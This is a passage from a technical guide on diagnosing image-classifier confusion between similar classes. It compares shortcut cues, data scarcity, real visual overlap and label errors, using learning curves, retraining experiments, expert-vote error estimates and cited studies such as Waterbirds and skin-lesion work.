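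Some uses of context are harmless. Neuhaus and colleagues call a cue harmful only when it can trigger the class without the object. A background that adds 0.2 to the wolf margin may do no damage when the wolf is clearly visible. The same 0.2 matters if the classifier only narrowly gets many huskies right in the intended setting, so the engineer should repeat the test on photographs from that setting and count how many answers become wrong.

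## Would more examples remove the confusion?

In the crossed test, a model classifying two lookalike animals and a model that had seen too few informative huskies gave the same four margins. Changing the training data can separate these causes, because adding photographs should reduce confusion caused by a shortage of examples but not confusion caused by a real resemblance. This is slower than editing pictures because each measurement requires retraining the model.

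### The learning curve of one pair

A learning curve shows how the error on new images falls as the training set grows. For a confused pair, the error is the share of test images of A and B that the model assigns to the other class. Hoiem, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Curves for Analysis of Deep Networks*, found that a simple formula fits the overall error of image classifiers closely:

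$$e(n) = \alpha + \eta\, n^{\gamma}$$

Here $n$ is the number of training images per class and $\gamma$ is negative, so the second term shrinks as $n$ grows and the error approaches the floor $\alpha$. Each doubling multiplies the part of the error above the floor by the same factor, $2^{\gamma}$. Two invented pairs show how to read the curve:

| Training images per class | Steep curve | Flat curve |
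|---|---|---|
| 250 | 20% | 20% |
| 500 | 12% | 19% |
| 1,000 | 8% | 18.5% |
| Estimated floor | 4% | 18% |

On the steep curve, the error falls by 8 points and then by 4. If every further doubling brings half the gain of the last, the remaining gains are 2 + 1 + 0.5 and so on, which add up to 4 points and leave a floor of 4%. On the flat curve, the gains are 1 point and then 0.5, so only another 0.5 remains and the floor is 18%. For any three errors $e_1, e_2, e_3$ measured at successive doublings, the same reasoning gives

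$$\alpha = e_3 - \frac{(e_2 - e_3)^2}{(e_1 - e_2) - (e_2 - e_3)}$$

The estimated floor is sensitive to small changes in the test results. With 200 test images, an error of 12% means 24 mistakes. Two more mistakes at that point would move the steep curve's floor to −4.5%, which is impossible, and two fewer would move it to 6.5%. Hoiem and colleagues also found that the estimated floor varied widely when they repeatedly fitted curves to four noisy measurements, while the error at the full training size and the expected gain from more data stayed stable. An engineer can therefore trust a forecast for the next doubling of the training data more than the estimated floor.

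The estimate also depends on the assumed shape of the curve. Theory usually suggests $\gamma = -0.5$, whereas the invented errors imply −1. Fixing the exponent at −0.5 and using only the last two errors gives 17.3% for the flat curve, close to the original estimate, but −1.7% for the steep one. In some experiments, the exponent has been much closer to zero, in which case error can keep falling slowly far beyond the last measurement.

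Several precautions make the curve more reliable. Hoiem and colleagues trained several models at each smaller size, for example four models on four quarters of the data, because one small sample may be unusual. The engineer should enlarge A and B by the same factor and leave the other classes alone. Drawing a separate curve for each direction of the confusion also helps. *Sample Size Planning for Classification Models* (2012) did something similar for blood and tumour cells, with one curve for each cell type. The engineer should check the labels first. In *Investigating classification learning curves for automatically generated and labelled plant images*, Beck, Bidinosti and colleagues (2022) found that a model trained with noisy labels needed disproportionately more images to reach the same accuracy. Wrong labels can therefore make a curve look flat even when the classes are easy to tell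 apart.

Even a reliable error floor of 18% doesn't identify the cause of the confusion. Suppose 18% of the test photographs show a husky on snow or a wolf without it. A classifier that uses only snow gets those wrong however many photographs it trains on, as long as snow goes with wolves as often as before. Now suppose that 36% of the photographs show none of the details that distinguish the two animals. A perfect classifier has to guess on those and gets half of them wrong, which is also 18% of the total. Splitting the errors by animal and background helps separate the two cases. The snow classifier makes all its mistakes on huskies with snow and wolves without it, but if the animals look alike, each should be misclassified on both backgrounds. A network too small to represent the difference would also have a high floor, so the floor depends on the model and its training as well as on the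 two classes.

### Why bias and scarcity overlap

Consider a training set with 1,000 photographs of each animal:

| | Snow | No snow |
|---|---|---|
| Wolf (A) | 950 | 50 |
| Husky (B) | 50 | 950 |

Snow alone predicts the right class for 1,900 of the 2,000 photographs, or 95%. The set is biased because snow predicts the class so well, and it is also short of examples, with only 50 huskies in snow. Doubling the set gives 1,900 photographs in each large cell and 100 in each small one. Snow still predicts the class 95% of the time, but the model now has twice as many counterexamples to learn from. If the confusion shrinks, the extra counterexamples may have weakened the shortcut, or the new photographs may have taught the model more about the animals.

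The engineer can also change the balance without adding photographs. Discarding 900 of the usual photographs from each class leaves 50 for each combination of class and background, so snow no longer predicts the class. If the model then does better on huskies in snow, the correlation was hurting accuracy, since the model was given no new photographs. If it does worse, the result is unclear, because the model has also lost 90% of its training data.

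Training on a balanced subset has worked on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land and water backgrounds. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) give its accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background as 89.1%, against 74.9% for ordinary training. The smallest of the four groups has 56 images, so a subset with equal groups can contain at most 224 of the 4,795 training images. So few were probably enough because the network had already been trained on ImageNet, and an engineer who trains from scratch can't expect the same result.

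### Adding images at random or only counterexamples

The deciding comparison adds 900 new photographs per class to each of two copies of the training set. One copy gets photographs gathered in the same way as the originals, and the other gets only counterexamples.

| Training set | Wolf, snow | Wolf, no snow | Husky, snow | Husky, no snow | Correct using snow alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 950 | 50 | 50 | 950 | 95% |
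| With random additions | 1,805 | 95 | 95 | 1,805 | 95% |
| With counterexamples only | 950 | 950 | 950 | 950 | 50% |

Both enlarged sets have 1,900 photographs per class, so a difference between the two models can't come from the amount of data. The test set should have equal numbers of all four combinations, or the rare ones will hardly affect the result. These invented errors show what to expect:

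| Main cause | Original | Random additions | Counterexamples only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow shortcut | 20% | 18% | 6% |
| Too few huskies with unusual coats, in any setting | 20% | 12% | 12% |
| Animals that look alike in the pictures | 20% | 19.5% | 19.5% |

If the counterexamples help more, that suggests a shortcut, but they might also help by showing a feature that only huskies in snow have, such as frost on the fur. The balanced subset described above helps rule this out because it contains no new pictures. The added photographs also need variety. If all the new huskies come from one sled race, the model may start using harnesses as a shortcut instead of snow.

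Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025) ran a similar experiment in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*. Using a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, they kept the size of the Waterbirds training set fixed and varied the share of counterexamples within each class.

| Share of counterexamples in training | Landbirds on land | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | Waterbirds on water |
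|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 34% | 22% | 94% |
| 5% | 99% | 78% | 46% | 91% |
| 25% | 99% | 95% | 74% | 90% |
| 50% | 98% | 98% | 84% | 83% |

Raising the share from 5% to 50% improved accuracy on waterbirds on land from 46% to 84%, without increasing the total number of images. The same birds appeared on both backgrounds in the test set, so differences between birds can't explain the gap. In the last row, where half of each class is on each background, the model still misclassified about one waterbird in six on either background, so the background can't be the main reason for those mistakes. The training set has fewer than a third as many waterbirds as landbirds, which may partly explain them. Some of the birds may also be hard to tell apart.

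Finding counterexamples takes work if nobody has recorded the background. One option is to pick the training images with the highest error, since a model that relies on snow will tend to misclassify huskies in snow. However, *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) argues that a single difficulty score can't measure the strength of both the class feature and the shortcut. The model learns the shortcut faster, and the shortcut dominates the score. A clear husky in snow, a blurred husky in snow and a mislabelled wolf may therefore get similar scores. Wrong labels are common among the images that models misclassify, so a person has to sort the difficult images into unusual, unclear and mislabelled ones before adding more like them.

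### Retraining only the final layer

An easier test is to check whether the model already has the features it needs. The engineer freezes every layer up to the features $\phi(x)$ and trains a new final layer on a small set of examples in which the suspected cue doesn't predict the class. Kirichenko and colleagues call this Deep Feature Reweighting. In the earlier example of the husky in snow, a new final layer could correct the mistake by giving snow zero weight.

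If retraining removes the confusion, the features must contain enough information to separate the classes. This makes it less likely that the classes really overlap, or that the network had so few examples that it never learned the difference.

To see what networks learn despite a shortcut, Kirichenko and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on versions of Waterbirds and tested it on birds against varied backgrounds and against plain grey. The table gives accuracy on the worst group:

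| Training birds on their usual background | Varied backgrounds | Plain grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94% |

Even the model trained without any birds on the "wrong" background recognised the birds well when the background was removed. Retraining the final layer on balanced data raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds, and from 46.9% to 88.3% for hair colour on CelebA. Average accuracy fell by about four points on both, as one would expect if the model had stopped using a cue that usually helps.

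These networks had also trained on ImageNet first, so their bird features may not have come from Waterbirds. The group therefore trained smaller networks from scratch on pictures with a handwritten digit above a second image, where the digit was the shortcut. When the digit matched the class in 95% or 99% of the training pictures, a new final layer could recover the class from the features almost as well as a model trained without the shortcut. The exception was when the digit matched the class every time and the second image was a photograph of a car or a truck. The photographs were much harder to learn than the digits, and the network had not learned them well enough. If the training pictures for two categories include no counterexamples, a shortcut may therefore be the reason the pair fails this test.

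The test also needs photographs that were left out of the retraining. A network with 2,048 features can almost always separate 200 retraining photographs perfectly, because it has more weights to adjust than photographs to fit, so its accuracy on those photographs doesn't show whether the features are useful. The data also need to be balanced. In experiments on films and emotional speech, *FiLoRA* (2026) found that misleading features separated the labels about as well as genuine ones. Good separation on the original, unbalanced data would therefore be weak evidence that the features describe the animals themselves.

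Later work has questioned what the method's success means. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) tested the method on photographs of skin lesions, where coloured patches appear only beside benign lesions.

| Test group | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch added | 65.0% | 98.6% |
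| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, with patch | 100% | 95.8% |

The model found more of the cancers but called many more harmless lesions malignant, so an engineer should check all four groups before concluding that the features were good enough. It still did better on malignant lesions with a patch than on those without, although the patches on the malignant lesions were artificial. Some of the features it kept responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one. Le and colleagues (2025) measured how much of each feature's heat map fell on the patch. The average barely changed, from 0.40 to 0.39, while worst-group accuracy rose from 37% to 71%. Heat maps are weak evidence, as the tests with planted cues showed, but here they fit the accuracy figures. Retraining seems to combine the same features better without removing the shortcut.

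Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, looked for the reason. They replaced either the object or the shortcut in a picture with one from another picture and measured how much the output changed. If $E_{\text{core}}$ and $E_{\text{spu}}$ are the two changes, the share due to the object is

$$\frac{E_{\text{core}}}{E_{\text{core}} + E_{\text{spu}}}$$

averaged over many pictures. It was 69.9% for an ordinary network, 81.6% after retraining the final layer, and 95.6% for a network trained without the shortcut. The two cues were usually in different places within each channel, but the network averages every channel over the whole picture before the final layer, which mixes them. Replacing the average with a trainable weighting of locations raised the share to 95.2%. If retraining the final layer fails, the missing information may therefore still exist one step earlier.

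The method has some theoretical support. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) reports that separate parts of a small two-layer network learned the shortcut and the genuine feature, which would let a new final layer pick out the genuine one. The mixed channels in Chew and Wang's experiment suggest that larger image networks separate the two less cleanly.

Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, studied why the method helps even when the retraining data are unbalanced. They varied the balance while keeping the amount of data constant, and found clear gains only when the retraining set was better balanced than the original one. As a control, the engineer can therefore retrain a second final layer on the same number of photographs with the original 95-to-5 split. If that layer also removes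 the confusion, the improvement came from something other than breaking the link with snow.

The new layer can also bring in a bias of its own. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, show that the usual training of a linear layer favours features that vary a lot. In effect, it minimises

$$\sum_k \frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k}$$

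where $v_k$ measures how much the layer uses direction $k$ and $\lambda_k$ is the variance of the features in that direction. If snow varies five times as widely as eye colour, its variance is 25 times as large, and using it costs only 1/25 as much. Rescaling the features so that all directions have equal variance, known as whitening, removes this preference. In a perfectly balanced set snow can't help much anyway, but sets collected by hand are rarely perfect, and whitening costs little.

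### How much overlap is real?

If nothing in the training data helps, the two classes may simply look alike in the available pictures. Statisticians call the lowest error that any classifier could reach the Bayes error. For two classes, it is the average chance that the less likely class is the right one:

$$\beta = \text{average of } \min\big(p(x),\, 1 - p(x)\big)$$

where $p(x)$ is the probability that a picture $x$ belongs to class A. Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, estimate $p(x)$ by asking many people to label each picture and taking the share who choose A. No model is involved, so a shortcut in the classifier can't affect the result.

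In this invented example, ten experts each label the same 100 photographs as "ferret" or "polecat". The last column uses a reliable record of each animal's species.

| Votes | Photographs | Minority share | Expected errors | Photographs where the majority was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 0 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 to 3 | 20 | 0.3 | 6 | 1 |
| 6 to 4 | 30 | 0.4 | 12 | 3 |
| Total | 100 | | 18 | 4 |

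Going by the votes alone, the minimum error rate is 18%, which would fully explain the flat learning curve. But the majority was wrong about only four animals, so a classifier that followed it would have a 4% error rate. The experts were less certain than they needed to be. If the records are right, overlap between the categories explains at most 4 of the 18 percentage points of error at which the curve flattened, and the engineer should keep looking for a shortcut or another fault in the model.

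Something similar happened with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. About 50 people had labelled each test image, and the estimated lowest possible error for separating animals from objects was higher than a vision transformer's actual error, which should be impossible. Ishida and colleagues point out that the people saw images shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, whereas the original labels came from searches for full-size pictures, so the labellers' uncertainty was partly due to the shrinking. When the researchers scored the transformer against labels drawn from the same people's votes, its error matched the estimate or slightly exceeded it.

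In *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) correct the vote shares by sorting the photographs by their share of votes for class A, then adjusting the shares to match a set of more reliable labels without changing the order. This works if the experts rank the photographs correctly, even when their confidence is wrong. Matching the labels on average is not enough, because giving every photograph a probability of 0.5 would do that for a balanced set and put the estimated minimum error at 50%, even for two classes that anyone could tell apart.

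Having too few experts causes the opposite error. If a photograph is equally likely to get either label, three independent experts will all agree a quarter of the time and split two to one otherwise, so the average minority share is 0.25 instead of 0.5. With a single expert, the estimated floor is always zero because there is no one to disagree with. Ushio and colleagues calculate that, with about 50 votes per image, the CIFAR-10 estimate is at most 0.28 percentage points too low for this reason.

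Experts can also agree because they share a shortcut. If they all recognise polecats by the forest, they will rarely disagree, even where the animals themselves are indistinguishable. Showing them the animal without its background removes that cue. They can also label the same photographs at full size and at the size the model receives. If they disagree less at full size, sharper input could separate the classes.

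Other estimators need only one label per image. *Bayes Error Rate Estimation in Difficult Situations* (2025) compares several on artificial data and gives minimum sample sizes, which depend on the number of features. When applied to a network's features, these methods measure overlap in the information those features retain, so two animals may overlap because the features omit the facial mask that separates them. Using a classifier's own probabilities in the formula is also risky. In most of Ishida and colleagues' artificial tests, this made the estimated floor too low, probably because neural networks tend to be overconfident.

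### Failing to see and failing to know

Models that answer questions about pictures add another possible cause. A vision-language model may recognise an animal and still give a wrong answer because it lacks a fact, and more photographs of the animal would not supply it. Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, separated these cases with a sequence of tests:

1. They asked the model whether the picture showed the right species, person or place, and repeated the question with three wrong names. The model had to say yes once and no three times.
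2. If it failed, they counted the thing as unknown to the model. As a separate test of image quality, they degraded pictures that the model had recognised until it no longer did.
3. If it recognised the thing but answered the original question wrongly, they asked again with the name included.
4. A correct answer then meant that the model knew the fact but had failed to recall it from the picture. Another wrong answer meant that the fact was missing.

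The team tested four open models from 2024 and 2025 on 2,116 questions about plants and animals and 4,863 about famous people, landmarks, logos and paintings. For plants and animals, the models failed to recognise the subject in 6.4% to 26.4% of cases. They recognised it but lacked the fact needed to answer in 50.7% to 63.8%, and had learned the fact but didn't retrieve it in 13.0% to 21.3%. One model recognised a pale tussock moth, which lives in Europe and Asia, but placed it on the east coast of North America.

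The researchers then trained small classifiers to predict the type of failure from the model's internal numbers. Depending on the prediction, GPT-5 repaired the image, named the subject, rewrote the question or supplied the missing fact. Accuracy rose by 31 to 39 percentage points. Supplying facts produced the largest share of the gain in most cases, but it would help with many wrong answers whatever their cause. The classifiers were also weak at predicting whether a fact was missing or merely not recalled, scoring 53.5 where guessing would give 49.8. Vo and colleagues describe their categories as practical labels rather than proven causes.

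For a confused pair, the recognition test needs to include the other class as one of the wrong names, to show whether the model can distinguish the two classes. The test drew its wrong names at random from the same broad group, such as another mammal for a mammal. A model could therefore pass by distinguishing a polecat from a giraffe, even if it couldn't distinguish a polecat from a ferret. Its confusion of polecats and ferrets would then count as a missing fact.

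## How do the checks combine, and what does a wrong verdict cost?

No single check identifies the cause of a confusion, so an engineer has to combine several. It makes sense to start with the quickest, because an afternoon of relabelling can save weeks of collecting photographs and retraining.

### From relabelling to retraining

A sensible order, roughly from cheap to costly, is:

1. Agree on what the two classes mean, then relabel the confused images and a sample of the training images from both classes.
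2. Count the visible cues in errors and in correct predictions.
3. Split the margin into concepts and compare the errors with correctly classified photographs.
4. Edit the suspected cue in photographs of both animals, with a control edit, and test pictures of the cue alone.
5. Retrain the final layer on photographs in which the cue doesn't predict the class.
6. Retrain the network twice, once with random additions and once with counterexamples only.
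7. Ask several experts to identify the animals that the model still confuses, and compare their answers with a reliable record.

The last step varies most in difficulty. A breeder's papers may be enough to establish a dog's breed, but identifying a skin lesion reliably takes a biopsy. The table shows the expected result of each check if the confusion has only one cause.

| Check | Shortcut | Too few telling examples | Shared features | Faulty labels |
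|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relabelling | Errors remain | Errors remain | Errors remain, many marked "can't tell" | Errors disappear |
| Counting cues | The cue is more common in errors than in correct predictions | Errors show unusual animals, in any setting | No clear difference | Errors match the class the model predicted |
| Splitting the margin | A background concept favours the wrong class more than usual | Evidence for the right class is weak | Large concepts cancel and small differences decide | Evidence favours the predicted class, correctly |
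| Crossed test | The margin follows the cue, and the control edit does little | The cue has little effect | The cue has little effect | The cue has little effect |
| New final layer | Confusion usually shrinks a lot | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Random additions | Little change | Confusion shrinks | Little change | Little change |
| Counterexamples only | Confusion shrinks a lot | About the same as random additions | Little change | Little change |
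| Expert identification | Experts are right | Experts are right | Experts disagree or are wrong | Experts agree with the model |

Results from a model that relies on a genuine class feature would also fit the shortcut column. "Little change" is weak evidence on its own, because a badly made edit or a small batch of new photographs would also produce it.

### Dividing the errors between several causes

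A confused pair can have several causes at once. One way to divide the errors between them is to fix one cause at a time and count how many errors disappear. In this invented example, a model predicts "wolf" for 100 photographs labelled "husky":

| Change | Errors left |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| Labels corrected | 85 |
| Labels corrected, snow replaced with grass | 50 |
| Labels corrected, random photographs added to the training set | 55 |
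| Labels corrected, photographs added and snow replaced | 35 |

Wrong labels account for 15 errors. Replacing the snow then removes 35 and adding photographs removes 30, but the two together remove only 50. So 15 errors disappear with either change, and crediting them all to one cause would be arbitrary. It is better to give a range. If the two changes remove $R_1$ and $R_2$ errors separately and $R_{12}$ together, the first cause accounts for

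$$\text{between } R_{12} - R_2 \text{ and } R_1$$

Snow therefore accounts for 20 to 35 of the errors, and the shortage of examples for 15 to 30. If single figures are needed, the midpoints are 27.5 and 22.5, which add up to 50. If experts can't identify the animal in 10 of the remaining 35 photographs, even at full size, those 10 errors can be attributed to resemblance. The other 25 are unexplained, and it would be a mistake to attribute them to resemblance just because no other cause has been found.

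Both changes need a control. Repainting grass as grass shows how many errors the editing alone removes, and retraining on the original photographs from new random weights shows how many disappear by chance. The engineer should subtract these, and also count the correct predictions that became wrong. Checking margins also helps, since almost any helpful change will correct a husky misclassified by a margin of 0.1. If the two changes together remove more errors than the sum of their separate effects, some errors disappear only when both changes are made, and the two ends of the range swap places.

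### How much does a flag raise the probability?

Often an engineer has only the results of one or two cheap checks and has to decide whether to go further. Suppose a check flags 80% of the errors that shortcuts cause and 20% of all other errors. Take as a starting point the 13.8% of mistakes that Vasudevan's panel classed as spurious. Of 1,000 errors, 138 then come from shortcuts, and the check flags 110 of them. It also flags 172 of the other 862. The probability that a flagged error comes from a shortcut is

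$$\frac{0.138 \times 0.8}{0.138 \times 0.8 + 0.862 \times 0.2} \approx 0.39$$

The calculation is easier to repeat with odds. The starting odds are 0.138/0.862, or 0.16, and each flag multiplies them by 0.8/0.2, or 4. One flag gives odds of 0.64, which is a probability of 39%. A second, independent flag gives 2.56, or 72%. A check that finds nothing divides the odds by 4, so on its own it lowers the probability to about 4%, and combined with one flag it returns the odds to 0.16.

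The second flag is worth this much only if the two checks make their mistakes independently. Two explanation methods applied to one model seldom do, because they use the same internal numbers. If the network's features mix snow with pale fur, a heat map and a concept score will both mix them too. Several kinds of heat map also highlighted a planted hospital tag in models that ignored it. *Let Samples Sing in Chorus* (2026) notes a related problem in the search for biases, where a pattern estimated from one model's features can mix the misleading cue with noise or with real differences in content. Its method therefore takes candidate cues from several representations of the same images, then tests each one in the model that needs correcting.

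Suppose the second method flags 90% of the shortcut errors the first one caught, and 60% of the first one's false alarms instead of 20%. The second flag then multiplies the odds by only 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, and the probability rises from 39% to 49%.

| Starting probability | One flag | Two independent flags | Two overlapping flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17% | 46% | 24% |
| 13.8% | 39% | 72% | 49% |
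| 40% | 73% | 91% | 80% |

An edited photograph is a better second check than another heat map because it usually fails for different reasons, such as traces of the editing. The two checks aren't fully independent if the engineer uses the same few unusual photographs for both.

The 13.8% is only an illustration for lookalike classes, because the panel counted any mistake between such classes as fine-grained. The true share for a lookalike pair could be anywhere in the table or outside its range. The 80% and 20% are invented, and real rates vary with the cue. An engineer can estimate the real rates by planting a similar cue in some models and leaving it out of others.

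### What each mistake costs

How sure you need to be that a feature is a shortcut before removing it depends on the harm each mistake would do. If leaving a shortcut in place would do five times as much harm as removing a genuine feature, removal is the better choice once the probability of a shortcut passes 1/(1 + 5), or 17%. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%, so a single flag that puts the probability at 39% is not enough and another check is needed.

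#### Suppressing a real class feature

Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024), in *Reactive Model Correction*, measured the damage that suppression can do to classifiers of skin lesions. The photographs contained plasters, pen marks and light reflections that went with particular diagnoses. A standard correction finds the direction $v$ that represents such an artefact in the network's activations $a$, and replaces them with

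$$a - v\,v^{T}(a - z)$$

where $z$ is the average for images without the artefact. Every image ends up with the same amount of $v$, so the network loses anything else that lies along that direction. The direction for reflections also responded strongly to pale skin and white patches, which may matter for the diagnosis.

The correction lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy on images without artefacts from 83.3% to 61.0%, and left its accuracy on images with artefacts unchanged at 80.4%. Applying the correction only when a detector found the artefact and the network predicted a diagnosis linked to it kept accuracy on images without artefacts at 83.0%.

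Bareeva and colleagues had identified the artefacts correctly, but the correction also removed other things, and that caused the harm. An engineer who mistook a husky's eye colour for a shortcut would deliberately remove useful information. Removing a cue can do harm even when the cue really is misleading. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, showed for a type of linear model that removal can lower accuracy even when the cue is equally common in every class. Removal can also make the model more susceptible to other misleading cues.

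In medicine, it is often unclear whether a cue is misleading. For example, a network may pick up a patient's age from a scan, and age can have a real biological link to the disease. *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing* (2022) proposes varying how strongly the network encodes age and checking whether its unfairness between groups changes too. If the unfairness doesn't change, the encoding of age is probably not its source, and removing it would not help.

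#### Collecting more data with the same bias

Adding more photographs from the usual sources can leave a shortcut intact, and adding a new source can create one. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained networks to detect disease in chest X-rays, using either one hospital's collection or two. They measured accuracy separately for ill and healthy patients from each of the two collections and recorded the lowest of the four results. Adding the second collection to the training data lowered this worst-group accuracy in 47 of 108 comparisons (43%), even though the test included patients from that collection.

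The likely reason is that disease rates differ between collections. Pneumonia appeared in 6.8% of the X-rays in one and 1.3% in another, so recognising the hospital helps predict the disease. In 37 of the 47 cases, accuracy rose for the patients whom this shortcut classifies correctly and fell for those it gets wrong. Discarding images until the disease rates matched often helped, but sometimes did worse than training on one or both of the full collections.

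Wildlife monitoring has a similar case, though with a different cause. In *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested BioCLIP 2, a model that can name species without extra training. It averaged 75.8% accuracy across 20 camera sites. When they repeatedly trained it on all the images a site had collected so far and tested it on the next period, the average fell to 53.2%.

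Jeon and colleagues suspected changes in the animals and scenery over time, so they also trained on images from the whole period at all 546 sites. At 214 of them, the model still did worse than with no extra training, so change over time can't be the only reason. Camera traps photograph whatever walks past, which left the images imbalanced, with two species making up about 71% of them at a typical site. Training on the same images but adjusting only a small set of added weights, with an objective that allows for how common each species is, raised the average at the 20 sites to 82.2%. This result supports imbalance as a cause but does not rule out a background shortcut, which they did not test for.

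#### Accepting a shortcut as natural resemblance

Harmless moles and melanomas look alike, which seems enough to explain why a classifier confuses them. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tested a network approved as a medical device in Europe. The researchers photographed 107 moles and 23 melanomas with and without violet surgical ink on the skin, then cropped out the ink.

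| Pictures | Moles called melanoma | Melanomas found |
|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 17 of 107 | 22 of 23 |
| With ink | 58 of 107 | 23 of 23 |
| Cropped to the lesion | 3 of 107 | 23 of 23 |

A clinic that attributed the 58 false alarms to the resemblance between the two categories would have sent dozens of people for unnecessary examinations or surgery, although cropping the pictures would have prevented nearly all of those false alarms. Cropping also gave fewer false alarms than the 17 on the pictures without ink, so most of those were avoidable too. Part of that improvement may come from showing the lesion larger. The researchers added the ink themselves, so the study measures the harm this mistake could cause but does not document a clinic making it.

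Identifying individual jaguars is even harder, because the model has to tell apart members of one species. *Are We Recognizing the Jaguar or Its Background?* (2026) points out that a model can score well by memorising where each animal lives. Its test compares matches based only on the jaguar with matches based only on the background, with the jaguar blacked out. A model that matches well on the background alone has learned something about the place.

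### Repairing a shortcut with few counterexamples

Even with the right diagnosis, a repair can fail if there are hardly any counterexamples. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared five repairs under these conditions. They used five datasets, each with two classes and one misleading cue:

- Squares: dark or bright squares, with the brightness of the background as the cue.
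- Smiling: faces that smile or don't, with the boldness of a watermark as the cue.
- Blond: people with or without blond hair, with gender as the cue.
- Camelyon17: healthy or cancerous tissue, with the colour cast of each hospital's images as the cue.
- Follicles: two stages of ovarian follicle, with size as the cue.

Every dataset except Follicles had two versions, with 800 training and 200 validation images. In the symmetric version, the cue matched the class in 98% of images. In the asymmetric version, the cue appeared in half the images of one class and almost none of the other. Each rare combination of class and cue had only eight training images. Follicles kept its natural bias and had more images of the rare combinations.

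Delzer and Bender then tried to repair a ResNet-18 trained on each version. Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) retrains the final layer on equal numbers of images from each group. Group DRO retrains the whole network with more weight on the groups that have the highest error. P-ClArC removes the cue's direction from the activations, as in the skin-lesion study, then trains the network a little further. RR-ClArC penalises the network for responding to that direction.

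Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) makes its own counterexamples by altering each picture until the network's prediction changes. A teacher then judges whether the class has really changed. If a bolder watermark makes the network classify a face as smiling when it still isn't, CFKD adds the altered picture to the training set as "not smiling". The share of altered pictures on which the teacher and the network agree also measures how much the network relies on the right feature.

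The table gives each network's accuracy before repair, averaged over the four combinations of class and cue, and the percentage points that each repair added or took away:

| Dataset | Accuracy before repair | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1% | +43.4 | +28.5 | +27.5 | +10.2 | +1.0 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1% | +23.4 | +24.3 | +17.1 | +9.0 | +5.8 |
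| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3% | +28.3 | +17.4 | +14.6 | +5.0 | +6.2 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4% | +27.2 | +21.1 | +6.2 | +4.6 | −1.2 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7% | +6.4 | +1.8 | +1.7 | +0.3 | +0.4 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2% | +11.0 | +2.4 | +0.9 | +1.0 | +0.7 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3% | +23.4 | +26.0 | +16.8 | +17.3 | +7.9 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4% | 0 | −0.3 | +6.1 | +5.6 | +6.4 |
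| Follicles | 72.5% | +11.4 | +7.3 | +4.1 | +6.7 | +10.2 |
| Mean | 64.7% | +19.4 | +14.3 | +10.6 | +6.6 | +4.2 |

CFKD came first in six of the nine cases, with a mean gain about five points above the next best. Bender is also one of its inventors, and the comparison favours CFKD by giving it a teacher that already used the right feature. This teacher, a network trained on a balanced version of the data, stood in for a human expert. The other methods received labels for the cue instead. An engineer separating polecats from ferrets may not have a reliable teacher. On asymmetric Camelyon17, CFKD brought no improvement, and Delzer and Bender could not work out why, partly because judging an altered tissue sample takes a specialist.

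DFR's inventors recommend retraining on images that the network has not seen, but Delzer and Bender reused training images to keep the comparison equal. For most datasets they used 32 images, which the network usually classified perfectly already, so it could learn almost nothing from them. The poor results therefore don't contradict DFR's earlier success on Waterbirds, and they aren't evidence against using it as a diagnostic test with unseen images.

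#### Finding the groups automatically

All the repairs except CFKD require knowing which images contain the cue. Delzer and Bender tried to identify these images with SpRAy, which groups images with similar heat maps. On Squares, the groups were almost perfect. On symmetric Smiling, SpRAy flagged 30 unsmiling faces as having a bold watermark, but only six did. On Blond, it produced no usable groups for either version, and often sorted the pictures by background colour instead of gender. On Camelyon17, it picked up a black bar across a few images instead of the colour cast.

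Even in the successful cases, the researchers had to draw the group boundaries by hand on plots of the data, because standard clustering programs almost never produced usable groups. They knew which cue they were looking for, and an engineer who doesn't would find this much harder. Poor labels can also make a repair harmful. On Follicles, RR-ClArC raised accuracy from 72.5% to 79.8% with the true labels but lowered it to 68.8% with SpRAy's labels.

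#### Choosing a repair with two validation images

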